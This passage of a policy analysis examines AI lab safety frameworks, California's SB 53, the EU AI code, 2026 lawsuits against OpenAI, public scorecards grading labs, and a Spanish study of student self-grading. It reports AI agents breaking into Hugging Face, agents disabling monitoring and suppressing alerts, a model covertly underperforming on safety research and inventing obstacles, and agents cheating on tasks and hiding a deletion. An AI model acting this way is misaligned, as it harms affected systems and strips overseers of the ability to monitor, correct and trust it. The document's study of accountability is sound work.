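The code leaves less to the labs than the American laws do. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similarly safe to an existing one, and the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. Each company sets its own security goal, but the goal must at least cover insiders and attackers not backed by a state. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also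 directs companies to keep risk staff independent and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly, which addresses the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

Signatories have been expected to follow the code since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

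| | Public | Confidential | What can lead to a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework and reports on new models, with redactions | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Breaking the framework; missing documents or incident reports; false statements |
| RAISE Act | Framework, with redactions | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
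| EU AI Act and code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports, which go to the Commission's AI Office | Failing to meet the act's duties; withholding information from the Commission or misleading it |

Under the European rules, a lab can give the AI Office an unflattering report without showing it to journalists and competitors, but the Commission may still act on it. In California, the framework is public and a lab can be fined for not following it, so the lab has two reasons to word it carefully.

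### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalizes a lab for doing less than it promised. The lab can avoid the penalty by doing more or by promising less, and promising less is usually easier. Several examples in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* show that some promises are also much easier to check than others. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several labs of breaking their frameworks.

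In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding, but anyone could compare the result with the limit. A later xAI model scored 49 per cent, just under the limit.

Google instead promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. The Midas Project suspected that Google was already running a new model. But the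 scores alone could not prove a breach, because "material" has no fixed meaning. A framework that only sorts models into risk levels, without saying what must happen at each level, protects the lab even more, because the lab could release a model at any level without breaking the framework.

Labs also have legitimate reasons for flexible wording. Safety tests change quickly, and a number that looks sensible one year may be meaningless the next. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing technical standards, because policymakers cannot yet know the best ones. So flexible wording alone does not show that a lab is trying to avoid liability.

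California's fines are also too small to explain much on their own. Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. At that rate, the company would bring in enough to cover the maximum fine for a violation in less than half an hour. A European fine of 3 per cent of the same revenue would be nearly $600 million. In California, a lab probably has more to fear from bad press, private lawsuits, demands for stricter laws and other consequences of a proven violation.

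### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, rather than using its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which still contained the promise to pause. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner than the voluntary policy.

| | Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood when SB 53 took effect | Frontier Compliance Framework, as Gallagher describes it |
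|---|---|---|
| How it classifies danger | Capability thresholds | Tiers of risk |
| What has to happen when a model is dangerous | Specified safeguards or, failing those, a pause | No binding safeguards |
| Legal status | Voluntary | Binding under SB 53 |

Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. Amodei defends the separate document as necessary for flexibility. The two views are compatible, since a company keeps flexibility by limiting what the law can force it to do.

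Keeping its more demanding policy voluntary, separate from its legal framework under SB 53, may also have helped Anthropic stay candid. If that policy had been the legal framework, publishing Anthropic's list of four shortfalls might have meant admitting to four violations, each with a possible fine of up to $1 million. A company in that position has good reason to set easier deadlines or stop publishing such lists. But the separation also means the state can enforce only the less demanding document under SB 53.

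This looks like the effect critics of the law would predict, but it is hard to know how much SB 53 changed because nobody knows what Anthropic would have published without it. Two months later, the company also dropped the pause from its voluntary policy. Breaking that policy carried no fine, so the company's promises could weaken without pressure from the law.

### OpenAI's disputed promises

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that, under OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

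OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a task over a long period without help. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, found no ambiguity in the passage.

On OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on an ability for which it lacked a good test. Under Anthropic's old policy, by contrast, such doubts meant treating the threshold as crossed. OpenAI's reply may describe what its drafters honestly intended, but this reading allowed the company to release the model without the disputed safeguards, and no independent body had to rule on the wording first.

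In May, OpenAI published a separate document for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework. In it, the company committed to assigning every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the European code's four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. This legal document was more demanding in one respect than OpenAI's voluntary one, which has no category for loss of control.

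It was also easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then the full version, then GPT-6 Astra, and none of the system cards contained the promised tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers without publishing them.

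In February, OpenAI could defend itself by disputing the meaning of a sentence. That defense was harder to use against the later complaint, because a promised label was either there or not. The contrast gives company lawyers an obvious reason to leave such labels out of the next framework. Legislators can limit this by specifying more of the content themselves, as New York has done. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) identifies how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the main open questions for California.

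### What followed the disclosures of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several labs gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. The most serious case was in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The labs' disclosures about these incidents soon had legal consequences.

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. SB 53 apparently did not require it to report the attack to the state, although this was the first major case the law seemed designed to cover. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that a senior official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI could therefore present its announcement as voluntary.

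However, OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face several days later. Once the victim knew, OpenAI could control the timing and detail of its own announcement, but probably not whether the story came out. Other findings were much less visible from outside.

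| Finding | How it became public | Could outsiders have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it | Yes, the victim already knew |
| An earlier incident in May | Journalists linked it to OpenAI | Yes, and they did |
| OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it in October | Probably not |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general, who published the number | Only where an outside system was affected |
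| GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so | OpenAI reported it in November | Perhaps, by testing the released model |

The October and November findings are the best evidence of candour here, because OpenAI could probably have kept at least the first one private.

OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the July attack. Their report contained embarrassing details, including that some 700 agents had joined in. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. The public thus learned much more about what the models had done than about what the company's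 managers knew and when. A company worried about liability would have chosen similar limits. A company that wanted a report quickly might have done so too, but that would not explain why OpenAI excluded its own response.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He accused the company of misleading the public about its safeguards while knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate protection. He asked the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and to make it give up profits from the risky ones. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited OpenAI's own October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report from the following month, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder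 to supervise.

By doing so, Bonta gave other labs a reason to hesitate before publishing similar findings. But he also accused OpenAI of disclosing too little. His office had subpoenaed the company, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. According to the complaint, it received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and said the suit singled the company out for a challenge that every major lab had identified. A court has yet to decide which account is right.

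The suit could also limit how much a minimal compliance document protects a lab. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled people with its public assurances of safety. If courts accept this kind of claim, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences even when it is not part of the lab's framework under SB 53. Anthropic would then benefit less than it seems to from keeping its two documents separate. Labs would also have a reason to make their voluntary policies vaguer, including the parts that now set ambitious goals.

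Four advocacy groups used similar law a few days before the state did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks a California court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint relies heavily on press reports of incidents, including some that outsiders noticed and some that the companies investigated themselves. Suing several labs at once reduces the disadvantage to the most open one, but a lab with little monitoring still finds fewer incidents to disclose and so gives its opponents less material.

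The European Commission may be the next to act. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

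As of early December, these threats had not stopped the labs from publishing unfavourable findings about their own models. Bonta had announced his investigation by September, and eight other states sued OpenAI in October over alleged harms from ChatGPT. OpenAI still published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* on 4 November. Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no such gap. OpenAI also said that its monitors had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

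This report was damaging for OpenAI, which was under investigation over its monitoring. The company could have described the low scores as an ordinary weakness of the model, or waited to publish until it had a solution. But it had reasons to publish besides honesty. Other labs may have the same problem and can help solve it, and a company accused of secrecy benefits from a public record of openness.

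The evidence from after the lawsuits is much thinner. On 3 December, three weeks after the advocacy groups sued Anthropic, its researcher Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that the team's new monitoring tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. This was frank, but criticizing research methods is less legally risky than admitting that Anthropic had broken a promise. Three weeks is also too short to judge the effect of lawsuits that may last for years. Lawyers could also be removing findings from drafts that outsiders will never see.

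### The case for penalties

Supporters of these laws point to what labs did when nobody could fine them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised world leaders that they would publish and follow safety frameworks. xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline, and a week later released the coding model that exceeded the framework's limit on lying. Gallagher also quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would drop voluntary scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's decision to abandon its pause fits the prediction, even if the company had good reasons.

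State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, based it on the principle of "trust, but verify", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (July 2025). In Ziosi's account of the reasoning, companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can write better rules later. On this view, even a framework that contains only modest promises can be useful, because the public can compare it with those of other labs and the company can no longer ignore it without risk.

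Still, SB 53 does much more to prevent a lab from quietly breaking a promise than from openly withdrawing one. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, but it does not need the state's permission. A lab can therefore be fined for breaking a promise only if the promise was in its framework at the time. This improves on purely voluntary promises, since a lab must explain the change in public and remains liable for earlier violations.

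Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A lab that has already been embarrassed by disclosure has an interest in making its competitors disclose too.

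The Trump administration is trying to overturn state AI laws. CSIS reports that the president created a task force in December 2025 to challenge them in court, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override them.

Verification has been the weakest part of the lawmakers' plan so far. Fines can deter labs from falsely claiming compliance only if someone can catch the false claims, and California dropped the audits that would have checked for them. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

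## Public scorecards that grade AI labs

Outside groups also put pressure on the labs by publishing scorecards that grade them side by side. A bad grade carries no fine, but journalists, investors, legislators and potential employees can read it. Most graders take much of their evidence from the labs' own documents, and a lab can often choose what to disclose in them. If graders mark a lab down for admitting a problem, the lab has a reason not to disclose the next one.

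### How the AI Safety Index works

The AI Safety Index is broader than most scorecards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, first published it in December 2024. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies in July 2026. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Anthropic's grade |
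|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests; major incidents; military use | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks, and who decides what to do | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI as capable as people or more so | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection for whistleblowers | B |
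| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for how models behave; incident reporting; positions on AI laws | B+ |

Seven outside experts graded the labs, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each graded only domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

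The institute converts letters to numbers on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point. It averages the experts' numbers within each domain and then averages the six domains. Anthropic's letters in the table convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. Its official score is higher, at 2.66, because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters.

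Every domain counts equally, however many indicators it has. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four governance indicators would make up about 4 per cent of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators would make up less than 2 per cent.

Some of the evidence comes from a 35-question survey that the institute emails to the companies. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, and most of the others cover outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams. The experts see the answers alongside the public evidence. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, under information sharing. Another indicator is endorsing the institute's 2025 statement against building superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can therefore improve its grade a little by cooperating with the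 institute or agreeing with it.

The institute also uses news reports and independent test results, but it cannot verify what companies say about themselves. It acknowledges it "must assume official reports are truthful". A lab that inflated its survey answers would probably benefit unless a journalist or an employee exposed the exaggeration.

### Why the grades changed

The table gives each company's score in the last three editions and, in brackets, whether it answered the survey.

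| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (no) | 2.67 (yes) | 2.66 (yes) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (yes) | 2.31 (yes) | 2.28 (yes) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (no) | 2.08 (yes) | 2.01 (yes) | C |
| Meta | 1.06 (no) | 1.10 (no) | 1.32 (yes) | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (yes) | 1.12 (yes) | 0.88 (yes) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (no) | 0.87 (no) | D- |
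| xAI | 1.23 (yes) | 1.17 (yes) | 0.65 (no) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (no) | 1.02 (no) | 0.47 (no) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (no) | F |

Three of the seven companies graded in the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) answered its questions. The seven companies' average score rose from 1.40 points that summer to 1.64 in the winter, then fell to 1.47 the following summer, losing most of the gain.

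Much of that rise probably came from changes in method. In the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the experts received an explanation of Chinese AI regulation for the first time, and commended several practices that Chinese law requires. The two Chinese companies among the seven, Z.ai and DeepSeek, account for about two-thirds of the total gain. DeepSeek gained more than any other company, although it did not answer the survey. The institute also dropped two tests of how well models resist attack, added three indicators for signing public pledges, and enlarged the panel from six experts to eight.

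Google DeepMind's gain had more to do with disclosure. The institute credited it with two improvements that winter. It had completed the survey and shared details of its whistleblowing policy. Neither shows that the company treated whistleblowers better. Its governance grade rose from D to C-, though the institute had also moved the lobbying indicator from that domain to information sharing, where Google's grade fell from B to C. Its grade for safety frameworks rose by a full letter in the edition in which the panel took over scoring them from SaferAI, another nonprofit.

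Meta's later rise is the most likely to reflect a change in practice. By summer 2026 it had run more internal and external tests of its models and published a fuller safety framework. But it had also begun to answer the survey, so its score may reflect both. xAI stopped answering and lost about half a point. It already had an F for current harms, and its scores fell most in governance and information sharing, where not answering is most likely to lower a company's score.

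Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points in 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C in the institute's table, although the accompanying text still gives it a C+. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the edition after the company dropped its promise to pause. One expert wrote that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but the panel also valued the policy's detail and its provisions for outside review.

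### Grading what labs promise and what they publish

Two research teams replaced expert discretion with fixed criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working for SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0 per cent, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment.

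Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have written much better frameworks without inventing new practices. Third place went to G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. This is awkward for an independent grader, though the researchers disclosed it.

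This method rewards firm promises, so "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers ignored system cards and other evidence of what the companies did. They chose frameworks because these are lasting commitments, and because including other evidence would have favoured companies that publish more research. As a result, Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, although Google does much better on the AI Safety Index. Meta described threats and later monitoring more explicitly in its framework, while Google used more discretionary wording. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with promises it does not keep, or badly despite careful work it never describes.

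The researchers give xAI as an example of the first problem. It released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised to share its test results. Because the researchers took written promises at face value, breaking one did not lower the score. This kind of grading encourages labs to promise more, while SB 53 encourages them to promise less. A lab with separate voluntary and legal documents can respond to both incentives by promising more in the first and less in the second. The researchers graded Anthropic on its voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the one for SB 53.

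In the other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether sixteen companies had kept eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole team then settled the rest.

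The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 and Apple lowest with 13. A company received a point only if the researchers found public documents showing that it had met the indicator, so a company that did something in secret scored the same as one that did nothing. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some may have had good security but chosen not to publish details that could help thieves. The researchers accepted that full openness could itself weaken security, but each indicator in this area had been met publicly by at least one company.

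Wang and colleagues write that companies "control their scores" by deciding what to publish. Such scoring rewards disclosure, but not always candour. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Many got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images because none of their models produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

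### Testing how models behave

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models directly. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's result is the average share of runs in which it cheated.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

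OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best rate, at 0.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates for several other models. The table lists these rates alongside the labs' marks on the three scorecards.

| Lab | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Safety framework | White House commitments | Cheating rate (lower is better) |
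|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 77% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Did not sign | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead by every method, which is some evidence that the document-based scorecards measure more than good writing. But four labs are too few to establish a pattern, and the measurements span two years. The gap between Google's two models is also larger than the gap between most labs, so a single grade for a company can hide large differences between its models.

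A lab cannot lower its cheating rate by wording a document more carefully. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for labs to train models on them but also harder for outsiders to check the test. The best models' rates depend on very few instances of cheating. If a model attempted each of the 25 scenarios five times and cheated once in total, its rate would be 20 per cent in one scenario and zero in the rest, or 0.8 per cent on average.

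Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot it, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known opportunities to cheat, so that a program can tell when a model takes one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses an automated monitor. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

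Above all, a test of cheating on ordinary tasks covers only a small part of safety. It does not measure how well a lab protects its model weights or whether its managers listen to warnings. It also might not reveal a fault like GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research, which outsiders learned about from OpenAI's own report.

### Finding a flaw or never looking

Suppose labs A and B have equally good policies and release equally good models. Agents built on either model sometimes switch off the software that monitors them. Lab A tests for this behavior, finds it, and publishes the result before it has a fix, while Lab B never runs the test.

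| Method | Which lab scores higher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Probably A | Experts can reward the testing and the disclosure, but may also penalise the flaw |
| Grading of safety frameworks | Neither | The two frameworks contain the same promises |
| Grading of White House commitments | A, if B publishes no comparable tests or limitations | Published evidence earns points and silence earns none |
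| Gray Swan's cheating test | Neither | The models behave in the same way, until A fixes the flaw |

The result under the AI Safety Index depends on the experts. If they grade A a full grade higher than B for risk assessment and a third of a grade higher for information sharing, A's overall lead is 1.3 divided by 6, or about 0.22 points. If the flaw also causes a publicly reported incident and the experts lower A's grade for current harms by a full grade, the lead shrinks to 0.05 points, and a slightly harsher panel would put B ahead.

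The 2026 edition gives some grounds for optimism. The experts credited Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave, and with properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission. They were less consistent in how they treated a lack of information. When grading the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

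Disclosure had more mixed results for OpenAI. It was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Future of Life Institute then told OpenAI to assess such risks earlier, but did not give that advice to the companies that had disclosed nothing about this. OpenAI still ranked first in risk assessment, though its disclosure gave critics a specific failing to cite.

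A third lab, C, could do better than either by finding the flaw and hiding it. It could publish its other tests, claim credit for thorough testing, and keep a clean record. A grader who relied on public documents could not tell that anything was missing. These scorecards can penalize a lab for publishing nothing, but they do little to stop a lab from withholding results selectively.

### Objections and the case for pressure

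The graders acknowledge most of the objections a low-scoring lab could raise. Good work may be invisible from outside, and some of it has to stay secret for security reasons. Detailed commitments can expose a company to lawsuits. In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute also conceded that its emphasis on self-governance and openness suited Western companies better than Chinese ones. Karnofsky's argument against compulsory external review at Anthropic applies here too, because a company can hardly use confidential details to answer an unfair grade in public.

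These objections apply most strongly to treating a grade as a measurement of safety. The graders reply that they also want to change what companies do. The institute says it aims to strengthen incentives for responsible development by making companies easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation when their reputation affects hiring or regulation, and that one company's commitment makes it harder for others to call the same step impractical. They accept that detailed promises create legal exposure, but consider this part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

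An older ranking of how technology companies treat their users' rights provides some evidence for such pressure. Wang and colleagues describe an analysis of the ranking's 2018 edition. The analysis drew on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 campaign groups, and found that the ranking gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. Such pressure may improve a company's conduct, or only its paperwork. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may also encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

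No study has isolated the effect of a scorecard on a lab's candour. The AI Safety Index has no comparison group of similar, ungraded labs, and its indicators and panel changed while the labs were changing their practices. The nearest thing to evidence is that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all began answering the survey after not answering it in earlier editions. This suggests that public grading can lead labs to disclose more, but the institute had no means of checking whether their answers were accurate.

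## Students whose self-grades count toward the mark

Universities can have similar students grade themselves with and without marks at stake, a comparison nobody has made with AI labs. Few researchers have tried it, although people have long believed that students can't be trusted to grade themselves for marks.

In the 1970s, some educators hoped that the marks students gave themselves could replace their teachers' marks. *Student self-assessment* (Nieminen and Boud, 2025), a review of 28 earlier reviews, gives two reasons why the idea failed. Self-marks agreed only modestly with teachers' marks. More importantly, making self-marks count gave students an incentive not to report what they really thought of their work. Boud argued in 1989 that self-marks were still usable under certain conditions, but researchers published little on the subject afterwards. One of the few direct tests comes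 from the University of Cádiz in Spain, and later writers have relied heavily on it.

### Two courses in Cádiz

In *Summative self-assessment in higher education* (2012), Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues compared two groups of first-year students, 122 in all, training to teach young children. Sixty took a course on tutoring and families, in which their self-grade made up 5 per cent of the final mark. The other 62 took educational psychology, in which the professor alone decided the mark. Tejeiro taught both courses, using the same methods.

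On the day of the exam, before it began, students in both courses rated how well they had learned each part of the syllabus. They also wrote down the final mark, from 0 to 10, that they thought they should receive. Tejeiro marked the exams and coursework before looking at the self-grades, so they could not influence the marking. The researchers expected students to be more accurate when their self-grades counted toward the mark, because they would take the task more seriously.

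Students could gain very little by inflating their self-grades. In the course where self-grades counted, the professor's marks went up to 9.5 and the self-grade could add at most 0.5, so each point students gave themselves was worth 0.05. A student who deserved a 7 and claimed a 10 would have gained 0.15 points out of 10.

| | Self-grade counted | Self-grade did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 60 | 62 |
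| Average self-grade | 7.72 | 6.89 |
| Average mark from the professor, out of 10 | 7.44 | 6.78 |
| Average over-grading | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the gap between the two | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| Largest over-grading | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Largest under-grading | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Correlation between self-grade and professor's mark | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Most students did not even take the free 0.15 points. The average self-grade in the course where self-grades counted was 7.72 (standard deviation 0.92), so very few students can have claimed a 10.

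On average, the self-grades show little sign of inflation. Neither class's over-grading was statistically significant by the usual standard, which is that chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than one time in twenty. Average over-grading differed by only 0.17 points between the class whose self-grades counted and the class whose self-grades didn't. Chance typically produces a difference of about 0.22 points, so this one could easily be accidental. Tejeiro and colleagues write in their abstract that over-grading was significantly higher where the self-grade counted, but their figures do not support this.

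The correlation was 0.33 without stakes, which is fairly weak, and almost zero with stakes. Only the first was statistically significant, but that does not prove that the two correlations differ. The standard test of the difference gives a z of about 1.3, which means the difference is about 1.3 times its typical chance variation. Two classes with no real difference between them would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in five.

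The researchers also compared the self-grades with the written exam alone, which left less room for the professor's judgment. The correlation was 0.351 in the class without stakes. For the class with stakes, they report a correlation of 0.270 and a p-value of 0.838, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least that strong if there were really none. These numbers are inconsistent, because in a class of 60 a correlation of 0.270 would have a p-value of about 0.04. A correlation of 0.027 would have a p-value of 0.838, so 0.270 is probably a misprint for 0.027. If so, z rises to about 1.8, and chance would produce a gap this large between the classes about one time in fifteen. That is stronger evidence of a loss of accuracy, but still short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

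The largest errors are the best evidence that the two classes differed. The ten students whose self-grades were furthest from the professor's marks were all in the class where self-grades counted. If every student had been equally likely to be among those ten, this would have happened less than once in a thousand times. Yet the gap between self-grade and mark varied only slightly more in that class as a whole, and without those ten students the class would have been at least as accurate as the other. So whatever happened there seems to have made a minority of students much less accurate and hardly affected the rest.

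Tejeiro interviewed the ten. Those who had graded themselves too high said they found it hard to judge their own learning or wanted the highest possible mark, and some did not know why they had done it. Some of those who had graded themselves too low also found their learning hard to judge, while others had wanted to avoid looking selfish or had become stressed. Counting self-grades toward the mark may therefore have led some students to grade themselves higher and others lower, which would reduce accuracy without raising the average much.

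The interviews are weak evidence about motives. Students explained themselves on video to the professor who had marked them, although he no longer taught them. Nobody from the other class gave an interview, so we can't tell whether its students would have offered similar explanations.

Some students would probably make large errors or be too modest when grading themselves even if no mark were at stake. In *Beyond the Accuracy Gap in Self-assessment* (Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues, 2025), 112 psychology students in Madrid scored an essay they had written for a research project. They received course credit for taking part. Their scores correlated only weakly with the instructor's, and most students slightly underestimated themselves. Stronger students attributed their low scores to pessimism about themselves, while weaker students attributed their high ones to optimism and overconfidence.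 All the students had to tell a researcher their scores aloud, which may have encouraged modesty.

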